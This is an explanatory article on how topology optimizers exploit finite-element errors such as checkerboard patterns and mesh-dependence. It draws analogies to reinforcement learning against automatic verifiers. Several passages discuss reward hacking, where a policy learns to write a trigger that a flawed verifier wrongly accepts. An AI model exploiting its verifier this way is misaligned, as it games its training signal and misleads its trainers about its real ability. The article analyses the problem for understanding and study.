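# How optimizers exploit numerical flaws in simulators, and what that predicts for training against verifiers

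## Optimizers, solvers and the errors between them

An optimizer is any procedure that changes a design, program or controller to raise a score. The score normally comes from a separate program, such as a simulator that predicts how far a bridge deck will sag under traffic, or a checker that compares the answers of a language model in training with an answer key. Because these programs make mistakes, the computed score, which is the number the program returns, can differ from the true score, which is how good the design really is. The optimizer works only with the computed score, and can raise it by finding better designs or by finding places where the program is wrong. An exploit is a design or behaviour whose computed score is high because the program is wrong about it.

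Structural engineers have dealt with exploits since the late 1980s, when they began using computers to decide where to put material in a structure. Some early designs were checkerboards of solid and empty cells, whose stiffness the software greatly overestimated. The engineers were well placed to find out why, because the mechanics of elastic structures is well understood and they could recompute a doubtful result with a finer approximation. Developers of language models now train against automatic checkers on a large scale, often without a better checker to test the results against. How much of the engineers' experience applies to language models depends on how similar the two forms of optimization are and what kinds of errors the scoring programs make.

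### Topology optimization

Topology optimization computes where to put material within a region so that a structure performs best. The engineer fixes the region, the supports, the loads and the amount of material, and the program works out the shape, including the number of holes. The usual measure of performance is compliance, the work done by the loads as the structure deforms. Lower compliance means a stiffer structure, so the score to maximize is minus the compliance. *Length scale and manufacturability in density-based topology optimization* (Lazarov, Wang and Sigmund, 2016) traces this version of the problem to work by Bendsøe and Kikuchi published in 1988.

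The whole method fits into a very short program, which Sigmund (2001) printed in full in *A 99 line topology optimization code written in Matlab*. It divides a rectangular region into square finite elements, small cells in which the solver approximates the deformation by a simple formula. The grid of cells is the mesh. Each element *e* has a density $x_e$ between 0 (void) and 1 (solid), and the program looks for the densities that solve

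$$\min_x \; c(x)=\sum_{e=1}^{N} x_e^{\,p}\,u_e^{T}k_0\,u_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{V(x)}{V_0}=f,\quad KU=F,\quad 0<x_{\min}\le x_e\le 1 .$$

Here $u_e$ holds the movements of the element's corners and $k_0$ is the stiffness matrix of a solid element, so each term of the sum measures the energy that the load stores in one element. The condition $V/V_0=f$ fixes the fraction of the region that the material fills. The equation $KU=F$ is the balance of forces, a large linear system that relates the loads $F$ to all the movements $U$. The lower limit on density keeps this system solvable when parts of the region are empty.

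The program then runs a loop:

1. Spread the material evenly over the region.
2. Solve $KU=F$ to find how the current design deforms.
3. Compute the compliance and, for every element, its sensitivity: the change in compliance that a little more material in that element would bring. The formula is $\partial c/\partial x_e=-p\,x_e^{\,p-1}u_e^{T}k_0u_e$.
4. Pass the sensitivities through a filter, which averages them over a fixed radius and so suppresses finer detail.
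5. Raise the density of elements where material does more than a threshold amount of good, and lower it elsewhere, with a cap on the size of each change. Adjust the threshold until the total amount of material is right.
6. Return to step 2, and stop once no density changes by more than 0.01.

Sigmund's standard example models half of a beam with a mesh of 60 by 20 elements, so the optimizer has 1,200 densities to choose. *A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization* (Ferrari and Sigmund, 2020) describes a faster successor to Sigmund's code, which ran on meshes of about 30,000 to 480,000 elements.

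The exponent *p* in the formula penalizes intermediate densities. A finished structure either has material at a point or doesn't, but a method that moves in small steps needs values in between. SIMP (solid isotropic material with penalization) allows those values but makes them inefficient, because an element's stiffness is its density raised to the power *p*, usually 3. At density 0.5 the stiffness is 0.5³ = 0.125, so half the material gives an eighth of the stiffness. At 0.8 it is 0.512. Moving the material of two half-dense elements into one solid element therefore usually improves the design. According to Lazarov and colleagues, *p* = 1 gives a well-behaved problem with a single best answer, but that answer has large grey regions, while *p* = 3 usually leads to designs that are nearly all solid or void. They add that the penalty works only if something limits the total material, since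 otherwise the optimizer can fill the whole region.

Critics objected that no real material follows the power law. Sigmund replied that he and Bendsøe had shown in 1999 that such a material can exist if *p* is high enough. In any case, engineers use SIMP to deliberately adjust the score and steer the search away from designs nobody can build.

The sensitivities in step 3 are calculated from the same computed movements as the compliance, so they are derivatives of the computed score, including its errors. If some arrangement of elements makes the solver overestimate stiffness, the unfiltered sensitivities point towards that arrangement just as they would towards a real improvement.

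### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a model or controller. The policy produces outputs, each output receives a reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, the reward comes from a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an output earns reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Some verifiers compare a final answer with a reference answer. Others run the output, such as a test suite that runs a program the policy has written. A verifier can also be another language model that judges the answer.

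One step of training goes as follows. The policy receives a problem and writes several answers to it. The verifier gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} .$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers and the verifier accepts one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected answer has −0.58. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to make the accepted answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Training repeats this over many thousands of problems.

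The RLVR loop resembles the structural one in that both score, find a direction and update. But RLVR never differentiates the verifier, so the policy has to produce an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. A structural optimizer can follow sensitivities towards a flawed design that it has never visited. Topology optimization returns one design, whereas RLVR returns a policy that will answer many further questions and can keep using an exploit that was rewarded during training.

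A verifier that either accepts or rejects an output can err by accepting a wrong one (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative). Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

### Why the best-looking design is overrated

Write the computed score of a design *x* as the true score plus an error:

$$S(x)=T(x)+\varepsilon(x).$$

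A large sum *S* can come from a large *T*, a large *ε* or some of each, so an optimizer that maximizes *S* favours designs with large positive errors as well as good designs. This happens even when the errors average zero over all designs.

The effect is easiest to see when all the designs are equally good. Suppose there are 1,000 such designs, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1%. A design picked at random has an expected error of zero, but the design with the highest score is the one with the largest error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates the expected overestimate by multiplying the standard deviation of the error by the expected maximum of *N* standard normal variables. That maximum is about 3.24 for *N* = 1,000, using the integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), so the top-scoring design is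 overrated by about 3.2% on average. The figure would be 1.5% with ten designs and about 4.9% with a million. The overestimate keeps growing slowly as the number of candidates increases.

Behind the example lies a general inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i S_i\Big]\;\ge\;\max_i \mathbb{E}[S_i].$$

The expected maximum score is at least the maximum of the designs' expected scores, because the highest score is never below the score of any particular design. If the errors average zero for each design, each design's expected score is its true score. The winner's computed score is then, on average, at least as high as the best true score, and so at least as high as the winner's own true score. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this the optimizer's curse in the context of decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options with uncertain values. They showed that people who choose the option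 with the highest estimate and take that estimate at face value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Real differences between the options weaken the curse. In one of Smith and Winkler's examples, three options have true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. When the options are equal (Δ = 0), the winner is overestimated by 0.85. At Δ = 1 the overestimate is still 0.54, although the estimates pick the best option 73% of the time, and at Δ = 3 it falls to 0.07. These figures come from their 2007 correction, as those first printed were too low. Errors that the options share matter even less, as Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) illustrate with an extract from the original paper. If an engineer enters the wrong stiffness for steel, every steel design's compliance is off by the same percentage and the ranking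 does not change, because only errors that differ between designs can affect which one wins.

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that an overrated decision may well be the best one available, even though the forecast of how well it will turn out is too optimistic. In the example with 1,000 equal designs, the optimizer's choice is as good as any other.

Selecting from more candidates can make the chosen one worse, depending on the errors at the very top of the ranking. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied best-of-*N* selection, in which a language model writes *N* answers and a second model's score decides which to keep. They first assumed that the true score is bounded and the error is independent of it. With normal errors, the winner's true quality keeps improving as *N* grows. With heavy-tailed errors, where very large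 values are uncommon but not negligible, it rises at first and then falls back to the average, because extreme scores eventually reflect error more than quality. When they instead made the errors largest on the worst answers, selection could do worse than a random pick, even with normal errors. On real sets of answers, such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

### Random, systematic and specification errors

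*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random verifier errors from systematic ones, the distinction that matters most for training. The probability of a random error can depend only on whether the output is right, not on the question or anything else about the output. For example, if a verifier flips each verdict with a probability of one in ten, rewording a wrong answer doesn't make it more likely to pass. A systematic error depends on some other property of the output, called its trigger. If a verifier accepts every answer that contains a certain word, that word is the trigger, and a policy can learn to write it. The verifier's error rate then changes during training, even though the verifier stays the same.

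Chance error on a small test set can greatly inflate the winning candidate's score, but testing the winner on new questions reveals the inflation. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

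That remedy does not remove systematic error. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give an example with no noise. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises in proportion to the dose up to 0.99, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited, perfect data. The line is a good model by the usual standard, with a typical error of about 6% of the maximum benefit. But its highest point is at a dose of 1, where it predicts 99.5% of the maximum benefit and the true benefit is zero. A second data set produces the same line, so checking the prediction against that line confirms the mistake. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin concede that so sharp a drop may be unlikely with a single variable, but argue that problems with many variables leave more room for such errors. In a simulation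 of matching refugees to cities, built so that no assignment could beat a random one, the standard method still reported employment gains of around 60%.

A finite element solver's errors are systematic. It returns the same compliance every time for the same design and mesh, so running it again doesn't expose the error. The normal errors in the 1,000-design example describe how errors might vary across designs, but even that is a simplification for a solver. Similar designs have similar errors, which is why an optimizer can reach an exploit through small steps.

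There remains the case in which the score is computed exactly and is still the wrong score. A specification error is a gap between what the score is defined to measure and what was wanted. If $W(x)$ is what the engineer wanted, the computed score splits into three parts:

$$S(x)=W(x)+\underbrace{\big(T(x)-W(x)\big)}_{\text{specification error}}+\underbrace{\big(S(x)-T(x)\big)}_{\text{solver or verifier error}} .$$

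A beam optimized for one downward load may be weak against a load from another direction, and even a perfect solver would give it a good score, because the objective doesn't include the other load. The fix is to add that load to the objective. Sigmund shows how to add a second load to his program with three extra lines and a few small edits, so that it minimizes the sum of the two compliances.

The same distinction applies when a policy reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem by faulty reasoning. The verifier makes no error in accepting that answer if the trainers defined the reward as a correct final answer. But if they wanted valid reasoning, they need a different reward, because a more accurate check of the final answer would still accept it.

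## Checkerboard patterns that the solver scores as too stiff

When a topology optimization program runs without its filter, large parts of the design often turn into a checkerboard, with solid and void elements alternating in both directions. The solid squares touch only at their corners, so the pattern would have no strength if built. Yet the program calculates that it is stiffer (lower in compliance) than a sensible structure with the same amount of material. *A Q4/Q4 continuum structural topology optimization implementation* (Rahmatalla and Swan, 2004) notes that checkerboards are frequent with the most widely used kind of model, which gives each element a single density and uses four-node elements, squares whose deformation the solver calculates from the movements of their corners.

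### Early interpretations

*Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) reports that engineers at first believed the checkerboards were some sort of optimal microstructure. This was reasonable because, in theory, a structure of fixed weight usually gets stiffer as its holes become smaller and more numerous, so a fine, regular pattern looked like an approximation to the ideal. *A simple checkerboard suppression algorithm for evolutionary structural optimization* (Li, Steven and Xie, 2001) mentions another interpretation, proposed by Díaz and Kikuchi in 1992, that a fine checkerboard represents a solid plate of half the thickness.

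Simulations of bone produced similar patterns. Weinans, Huiskes and Grootenboer (1992) modelled the upper end of a thigh bone in *The behavior of adaptive bone-remodeling simulation models*. Density rose in elements where the strain energy per gram of bone was above a set value and fell where it was below. The simulation started from a uniform density, but most elements ended up completely full or completely empty. Averaged over a few elements, the densities resembled those of a real thigh bone. The researchers suggested that trabecular bone, the spongy tissue inside the ends of long bones, might be a fractal that grows by the same process.

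They considered whether the solver was at fault, but on a simpler test plate the patchwork persisted when they switched to eight-node elements, so they attributed it to the growth rule. A later paper, *Numerical instabilities in bone remodeling simulations*, distinguishes two effects. Far from the load, the simulations produce solid columns next to empty regions, which agrees with the anatomy of the bone's shaft. Near the load, they produce abrupt jumps in density where real bone has a continuous range of intermediate values.

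Jog and Haber showed in *Stability of finite element models for distributed-parameter optimization and topology design* (1994; journal version 1996) that the cause of the checkerboards was numerical rather than physical. Díaz and Sigmund (1995) calculated how stiff a checkerboard appears when its material can deform only in the ways that the finite elements allow.

### Why four-node elements overrate the pattern

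Imagine a large sheet filled with a checkerboard, and stretch it by a given amount. The more energy the sheet stores at that stretch, the stiffer it is. With four-node elements, the answer follows in four steps:

1. Suppose that the strain, the relative stretching of the material, is the same everywhere. Then every solid element carries the same stress and pulls on its four corner nodes. The void elements pull on nothing.
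2. Exactly two solid elements meet at each node, and they lie diagonally opposite each other. A uniformly stressed square exerts equal and opposite forces at opposite corners, so the two pulls on the node cancel.
3. Every node is therefore in balance, which means that uniform strain satisfies the solver's equation $KU=F$. The equation has only one solution, thanks to the lower limit on density, so uniform strain is the solver's answer.
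4. Each solid element stores as much energy as it would in a fully solid sheet, and each void element stores almost none. The computed stiffness is the plain average of solid and void, or 0.5 times that of solid material.

The argument works for stretching in any direction and for shear. A solid plate of half the thickness would also have a value of 0.5, which explains the 1992 interpretation.

A real checkerboard behaves differently because the edges of its squares can curve. Pulling the sheet deforms the material next to each corner contact but hardly stretches the rest of the square. A contact at a single point cannot transmit a force without unlimited stress, and the stiffness of a fine solid-void checkerboard is zero. Four-node elements can't reproduce any of this because their edges stay straight.

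Nine-node elements add a node at the middle of each edge and one in the centre. Each mid-edge node belongs to one solid and one void element, and the void element exerts no force to balance the solid one's pull. The node therefore moves, the edge curves, and the solid square loses most of its strain energy. The stiffness along one axis drops from 0.5 with four-node elements to 0.172, which is much closer to the truth but still well above zero.

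### The same material in other arrangements

An overrated pattern affects the result only if it outscores the alternatives. Suppose that the sheet stretches equally in both directions, and take a solid with a stiffness of 1 along each axis (the component $E_{1111}$) and a Poisson's ratio of 0.3, which measures how much a material narrows when stretched. At unit strain in both directions, solid material stores

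$$W=\tfrac12\,(1+1+2\times 0.3)=1.3 .$$

The four-node checkerboard stores half of this, 0.65. For nine-node elements, symmetry leaves a single unknown, the extra movement *a* of the mid-edge nodes. In a solid element that extends from −1 to 1 in each direction, the displacements are

$$u=x+a\,x(1-y^2),\qquad v=y+a\,y(1-x^2),$$

and the average energy works out to

$$W(a)=1.3+1.733\,a+0.978\,a^2 .$$

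The minimum is 0.532, at *a* = −0.886, where the middle of each edge moves only 11% as far as it would under uniform strain. Since half of the sheet is void, the checkerboard stores half that amount, 0.266.

The best real material with half its volume solid is a layered one. Its energy follows from the bound of Hashin and Shtrikman, a standard limit on the stiffness of mixtures. For a solid fraction ρ, bulk modulus *k* = 0.65 and shear modulus *μ* = 0.35, the bound gives

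$$W=\frac{2\rho k\mu}{(1-\rho)k+\mu}=0.337\quad\text{at }\rho=\tfrac12 .$$

Uniform grey material under the SIMP power law stores 1.3 × 0.5^*p*.

| Arrangement of half the material | Energy stored |
|---|---|
| Checkerboard, computed with four-node elements | 0.650 |
| Best layered material that could exist | 0.337 |
| Uniform grey, SIMP with *p* = 2 | 0.325 |
| Checkerboard, computed with nine-node elements | 0.266 |
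| Uniform grey, SIMP with *p* = 3 | 0.163 |
| Fine checkerboard in reality | 0 |

The four-node solver calculates that the checkerboard stores almost twice as much energy as any real mixture could, and four times as much as uniform grey at the usual *p* = 3. The gap with uniform grey comes from SIMP's penalty, which reduces the stiffness of grey elements but doesn't affect a checkerboard, whose elements are all either solid or void. At *p* = 1, where there is no penalty, the calculated energy is 0.65 for both.

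With nine-node elements, the outcome depends on the alternative. The original method of Bendsøe and Kikuchi gives each element a perforated or layered material in place of the power law. At half density the best such material stores 0.337, more than the checkerboard's 0.266, and Sigmund and Petersson report that eight- or nine-node elements mostly prevent checkerboards with this method. With SIMP, uniform grey wins only as long as

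$$1.3\times 0.5^{\,p}>0.266,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p<2.29 .$$

Sigmund and Petersson quote this limit from Díaz and Sigmund's example. At *p* = 3, the checkerboard again scores higher, even with the better elements.

### How gradients lead to the pattern

A high score alone would not make checkerboards common, because the optimizer also has to find them. Start with a uniform sheet of density 0.5, and raise the density of every other element by δ while lowering the rest by δ. The strain in the four-node model stays uniform, by the same cancellation of forces as before, so the relative stiffness is again a plain average:

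$$\tfrac12\left[(0.5+\delta)^3+(0.5-\delta)^3\right]=0.125+1.5\,\delta^2 .$$

The stiffness rises with every increase in δ, from 0.125 for the uniform sheet to 0.5 for the finished checkerboard, so the optimizer never has to pass through a less stiff design. When δ is exactly zero, all the sensitivities are equal and the optimizer leaves the sheet unchanged. But loads and supports soon create small differences between elements, which then grow. When *p* = 3 and the strains are equal, sensitivity is proportional to the density squared, so an element with a density of 0.51 has a sensitivity about 8% higher than its neighbour at 0.49. The update therefore moves material from the sparser element to the denser one.

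Four-node elements correctly model stripes one element wide under this strain. With densities of 0.6 and 0.4, the striped sheet stores 0.147, less than the uniform sheet's 0.163, because the sparser stripes stretch more and take strain off the denser ones. The four-node solver gives 0.182 for a checkerboard with the same densities, because in the model the sparser elements stretch no more than the denser ones.

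*A novel algorithm to resolve lack of convergence and checkerboard instability* (Calvo-Gallego, Pivonka and colleagues, 2020) describes the same feedback in bone simulations, using a two-element model from Weinans and colleagues. The elements stand side by side under a shared plate, so both must shorten by the same amount. If one becomes slightly denser, it also becomes stiffer and carries more of the load, so the growth rule adds more bone to it. Weinans and colleagues proved that an equal split is unstable whenever stiffness rises faster than in proportion to density. With stiffness proportional to density squared, the model ends with one empty element and one dense one, which together need only 79% of the mass of the equal split.

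For two columns under one plate, this gain is real because the columns do deform equally, so Weinans and colleagues were partly right to attribute their patchwork to the growth rule. But a checkerboard of four-node elements wrongly imposes equal strain on solid and void elements in every direction at once.

The advantage of a checkerboard also depends only on how a small group of neighbouring elements deforms, so the pattern can begin in many places at once without coordination across the structure. An optimizer that adjusts each element separately is well suited to building it.

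### Jog and Haber's stability condition

Jog and Haber found a more general reason why some elements are vulnerable. A topology optimization program approximates both density and displacement. If it approximates displacement too crudely relative to density, some density patterns have no effect on the displacement. The checkerboard is such a pattern for four-node elements. Its forces cancel at every node, so the displacements are the same as for a uniform sheet under the same strain.

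A similar problem was already known in computations of slow viscous flow (Stokes flow). The two fields there are pressure and velocity, and a poor combination of approximations can produce false pressures that alternate from cell to cell. Jog and Haber adapted the theory and proposed patch tests, small trial problems that identify unstable elements. Sigmund and Petersson explain that the tests check for small changes in the design that the solver's equations leave undetermined. The equations likewise don't determine the choice between a checkerboard and a uniform sheet at *p* = 1.

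Rahmatalla and Swan list Jog and Haber's findings that, with one density per element, four-node elements are unstable and eight- and nine-node elements are stable. But Jog and Haber also mentioned checkerboards in a few cases with the supposedly stable elements, and later researchers confirmed mild ones.

The equal-stretch example suggests how both findings can be true. Jog and Haber's analysis is linearized, so it covers only small changes in density. For nine-node elements at *p* = 3, a checkerboard with densities of 0.6 and 0.4 stores 0.150, less than the uniform sheet's 0.163. The checkerboard overtakes the uniform sheet only when its densities reach about 0.83 and 0.17, and the finished pattern stores 0.266. The solver therefore correctly penalizes small steps away from uniform grey, but larger steps in the same direction can reach a high score. An optimizer that follows gradients from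 a uniform start would normally move back toward uniform grey, whereas one that takes large steps or starts from a patchy design might not.

### Smoothing the final picture

The easiest response to a checkerboard is to blur it. Standard plotting software extends each element's density to its corners, averages the values that meet there and interpolates between them, so a region of alternating solid and void appears as an even grey. Sigmund and Petersson advise against this because blurring leaves the underlying problem unsolved, and they warn that many commercial programs smooth their output automatically.

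Smoothing can hide empty elements in plots of bone simulations. When Weinans and colleagues ran their square plate on coarse meshes, many elements ended up empty, but the smoothed plots showed no voids. They noted that this kind of interpolation was typical of finite element programs. Averaged measures of progress can also mislead. Calvo-Gallego and colleagues point out that total bone volume can settle while individual elements keep changing, because gains in some offset losses in others. They therefore also tracked the average size of the changes, regardless of sign.

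Smoothing changes neither the score nor the design. If an engineer builds the grey region as a porous material, it will have that material's stiffness, not the stiffness the solver computed for the checkerboard.

### Better elements

Changing the elements corrects the score itself but takes more computing time. In one example from Li and colleagues, a plate optimized to resist buckling, eight-node elements removed the checkerboard but took five times as much computing time. With SIMP, the limit on *p* still applies.

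Giving each element more ways to move does not necessarily correct the overestimated stiffness. In *Effects of planar element formulation and numerical integration order*, Long, Loveday and Groenwold (2009) examined four-node elements whose corners can also rotate. Although these elements derive from an eight-node element, they give a checkerboard exactly the same stiffness as ordinary four-node elements. Long and his colleagues lowered the computed stiffness with eight- and nine-node elements by evaluating the energy at fewer points within each element. In *Checkerboard-free topology optimization using non-conforming finite elements*, Jang, Jeong and colleagues (2003) kept to four nodes and eliminated the pattern with elements that need not fit together exactly along their shared edges. So the number of nodes matters less than whether the elements can deform in the way that makes a real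 checkerboard weak.

In 1993, Bendsøe and colleagues tried another method borrowed from Stokes flow that needs less computation. It groups neighbouring elements into patches that act as a kind of larger element. Sigmund and Petersson report that patches reduce checkerboards but don't eliminate them.

Rahmatalla and Swan instead changed the density field, assigning densities to the nodes and interpolating between them. Density could then no longer jump from one element to the next, which made an element-by-element checkerboard impossible. On a coarse mesh of 60 by 10 elements, however, their optimized beam contained stacked layers and isolated islands of material that were hard to interpret as a structure. These faded on finer meshes. Jog and Haber had already classed this combination of elements and densities as unstable, but they had not shown what the instability would look like.

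The problem returned when engineers began to put many densities inside one element to get detailed designs without much more computation. Groen, Langelaar and colleagues (2017), in *Higher-order multi-resolution topology optimization using the finite cell method*, used elements with fourth-degree polynomials, which are far more flexible than four-node elements, and gave each one a 5 by 5 grid of densities. Without a filter, the optimizer produced a beam full of abrupt jumps between solid and void. When they recomputed the beam's compliance with a more accurate model, they found that the original model had greatly overestimated its stiffness. The flexible elements could represent an ordinary checkerboard better, but the finer densities let the optimizer create new patterns that the elements could not represent.

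Gupta, van Keulen and Langelaar (2018), in *Design and analysis adaptivity in multi-resolution topology optimization*, call these artefacts QR-patterns. Their rule is that an element should not have more densities than independent ways to deform. A tenth-degree element has 239 ways to deform, so it can take a grid of 15 by 15 densities. Following the rule is not sufficient, since an ordinary four-node element has only one density and five ways to deform but still allows checkerboards. Gupta and colleagues therefore also recompute each element's energy with a polynomial one degree higher, and use the higher degree in later rounds where the two results differ strongly.

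### The eight-neighbour filter

Sigmund's 1994 filter leaves the elements as they are but replaces each element's sensitivity with a weighted average over the element and its eight direct neighbours. The reason this works is easiest to see in the version by Li and colleagues, which averages the sensitivities at each node and then averages the four nodes of each element. On a square mesh, the element gets a weight of 1/4, the four neighbours that share an edge get 1/8 each, and the four that share only a corner get 1/16 each.

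In a checkerboard, the edge neighbours of a solid element are void and its corner neighbours are solid. If solid elements have sensitivity *s* and void elements *v*, the filtered value for a solid element is

$$\tfrac14 s+4\cdot\tfrac18 v+4\cdot\tfrac1{16}s=\tfrac12(s+v).$$

The same sum with *s* and *v* exchanged gives a void element the same value. Because the values are equal, the optimizer can no longer improve the design's score by moving material between solid and void elements.

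Li and colleagues tested the filter on a cantilever of 51 by 21 elements that had severe checkerboards. It removed the pattern and added little computation. In a second example, which aimed to lower a structure's natural frequency of vibration, some of the checkerboard remained, so they had to apply the average twice, which brings in a second ring of neighbours.

The filter does not correct the score, so the program still returns the false stiffness when given a finished checkerboard. The filter also changes the search in a way that does not correspond to any stated problem. Sigmund and Petersson class it as a heuristic method and object that such methods simply produce "pictures that people want to see". They still recommend its fixed-radius extension as one of the two most promising approaches of the time.

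*Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) proves that, when the problem includes a filter, every isolated local optimum of the continuous problem has a sequence of finite element designs that approach it as the mesh gets finer. These designs are themselves local optima and have no checkerboards. This offers some reassurance that good designs exist, but it doesn't guarantee that an optimizer will find one.

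### Prediction 1: the most favourable reachable error matters

Four-node elements are accurate enough for many ordinary structures and exact for the stripes in the example. An engineer who checked the solver on a sample of sensible designs could find a small average error and still get checkerboards from the optimizer. A large error can also be harmless. Nine-node elements give the checkerboard a score of 0.266 when the true value is zero, but at *p* = 2 this doesn't matter because uniform grey scores 0.325. At *p* = 3 the error is the same, but the checkerboard scores higher than uniform grey.

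Groen and colleagues similarly concluded from their experiments that the solver can be inaccurate on disconnected designs, as long as it scores them worse than connected ones and the sensitivities reflect the difference. A filter with a radius of only two density cells achieved this in their beam, even with elements 15 cells wide. They still insist on recomputing the final design with a more accurate model.

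If other optimizers behave the same way, the harm from a scoring program's errors should depend on the most favourable error the optimizer can reach, not on the average error. An error is favourable if the flawed output scores higher than the good outputs available to the optimizer. How easily the optimizer can reach it depends on whether it can follow sensitivities to the flawed output or must find it by chance. Two verifiers with the same error rate on a test set should therefore affect training very differently if one makes random errors and the other wrongly accepts answers with a trigger that the policy can learn to write. The prediction would be wrong if the damage followed the average error rate in both cases.

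## Designs that change whenever the mesh is refined

Better elements can remove checkerboards, but a finer mesh doesn't always improve a design. Sigmund and Petersson show this with the MBB beam, a standard test problem named after an aerospace company, in which a beam supported at both ends carries a load in the middle. SIMP produced a simple frame with 600 elements, but with 5,400 it produced a different frame with many more and thinner bars. Refinement should give a better model of the same structure, with smoother edges, but here it changed the structure. Engineers call this mesh-dependence.

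*Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* notes that the bars still become thinner with every refinement of the mesh, even with elements that prevent checkerboards.

### Why finer designs keep scoring better

A row of columns shows the cause. Suppose that a long deck carries an even load and rests on columns, and that the optimizer can choose the spacing *s* of the columns but not the total amount of material in them. Halving the spacing gives twice as many columns, each half as thick. Together they have the same cross-section as before and carry the same load, so they shorten by the same amount. The deck sags less because the gaps are shorter. In beam theory, its contribution to the compliance per metre is proportional to $s^4$. If deck and columns contribute equally at a spacing of $s_0$, and the columns' share counts as 1, then

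$$c(s)=1+\left(\frac{s}{s_0}\right)^4 .$$

The compliance is 2 at the original spacing, 1.0625 at half of it, 1.0039 at a quarter and 1.0002 at an eighth. Every halving brings the compliance closer to 1, but no design reaches it, so the problem has no best design.

The formula gives the exact compliance within beam theory, so no solver error is involved. But compliance doesn't account for thin columns buckling more easily and costing more to make. The gains from splitting become tiny, but an optimizer that minimizes only compliance will continue until the columns are one element wide. A finer mesh then lets it split them again.

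In 1981, Cheng and Olhoff optimized the thickness of plates and found that finer meshes produced more and thinner ribs. *Filters in topology optimization* (Bourdin, 2001) cites mathematical studies from the 1970s and 1980s that explain why this happens. A sequence of ever better solid-or-void designs can approach a material full of microscopic holes, which is not itself a solid-or-void design.

SIMP allows intermediate densities, but at the usual *p* = 3 it has the same problem. Talischi and Paulino explain in *An operator splitting algorithm for Tikhonov-regularized topology optimization* (2013) that the penalty pushes designs back towards solid and void, which again favours fine detail.

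Any single mesh has a best design, because the elements limit how fine the detail can be. The mesh therefore acts as an unintended design restriction, and such restrictions can worsen the result. For example, Sigmund, Aage and Andreassen point out in *On the (non-)optimality of Michell structures* that allowing only frame-like structures is "a rather severe design restriction".

### Ties and local optima

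Designs can also differ between meshes because several are equally good. If the deck in the example is rigid, it doesn't sag, and the compliance is 1 at every spacing. Sigmund and Petersson give a similar case, a structure under tension in one direction, where one thick bar performs exactly as well as several thin bars with the same total cross-section. A finer mesh allows thinner bars, but using them doesn't make the structure stiffer. No numerical scheme can choose between these designs by stiffness, though a minimum bar size will rule out the more finely divided ones.

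Local optima also make designs sensitive to the mesh. Sigmund and Petersson warn that small changes in the number of elements, the filter or the step size can drastically change the final design. Engineers reduce this sensitivity with continuation, which starts from an easier version of the problem and gradually changes it into the real one. For example, they may start with a low *p* and raise it, or with a large filter radius and shrink it.

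Two different designs on two meshes therefore don't show that a problem has no optimum. The evidence is stronger if the bars keep getting thinner and the structures really get stiffer over a series of finer meshes.

### Relaxation: allowing the fine material

One remedy is to let the optimizer use the limit that the designs approach. In the column example, the limit of infinitely many thin columns is a uniform block of porous material that supports the deck everywhere. If the optimizer may use that block, it reaches a compliance of exactly 1, and the problem has a best design. Mathematicians call this relaxation because it enlarges the set of permitted designs.

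Bendsøe and Kikuchi's original method, which uses perforated or layered elements, works this way. For compliance, materials layered at several scales are enough to guarantee that an optimum exists. A broader version allows any physically possible elastic material, which makes the stored energy proportional to density. The problem is then the same as choosing the thickness of a sheet, or SIMP with *p* = 1.

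The version with the proportional rule gives an upper limit on how stiff any design could be, though the limit may be loose. In the equal-stretch example from the checkerboard section, the stored energy with half the material is 0.65 under the proportional rule, but only 0.337 for the best real mixture of solid and void.

Relaxed designs usually contain large areas of composite, which are hard to manufacture. An engineer who wants a solid-or-void part can then penalize intermediate densities, but this brings back the preference for fine detail unless something else limits it.

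### Restriction: limiting the detail

The other remedy is to rule out fine detail. If the columns in the example must have a minimum thickness, their spacing can't fall below some value, and the best design uses that value. The engineer sets the minimum thickness and may base it on what a machine can make.

Perimeter control limits the total length of the edges in the design, including the edges of holes. Each column has two long edges, so a limit on the perimeter also limits the number of columns. Ambrosio and Buttazzo proved in 1993 that an optimum exists under such a limit, and Haber, Bendsøe and Jog implemented the method in software in 1996. Because the limit applies to the whole structure, the optimizer can still use a very thin bar in one place if it saves edge length elsewhere. The limit also doesn't directly determine the thickness of the bars, so engineers have to find a suitable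 value by trial. If they set it too low, the problem may have no solution. Talischi and Paulino report that the method has "perhaps fallen out of favor", partly because the perimeter is hard to handle numerically.

Slope constraints limit how quickly density can change from one point to the next:

$$\left|\frac{\partial x}{\partial x_1}\right|\le G,\qquad \left|\frac{\partial x}{\partial x_2}\right|\le G,$$

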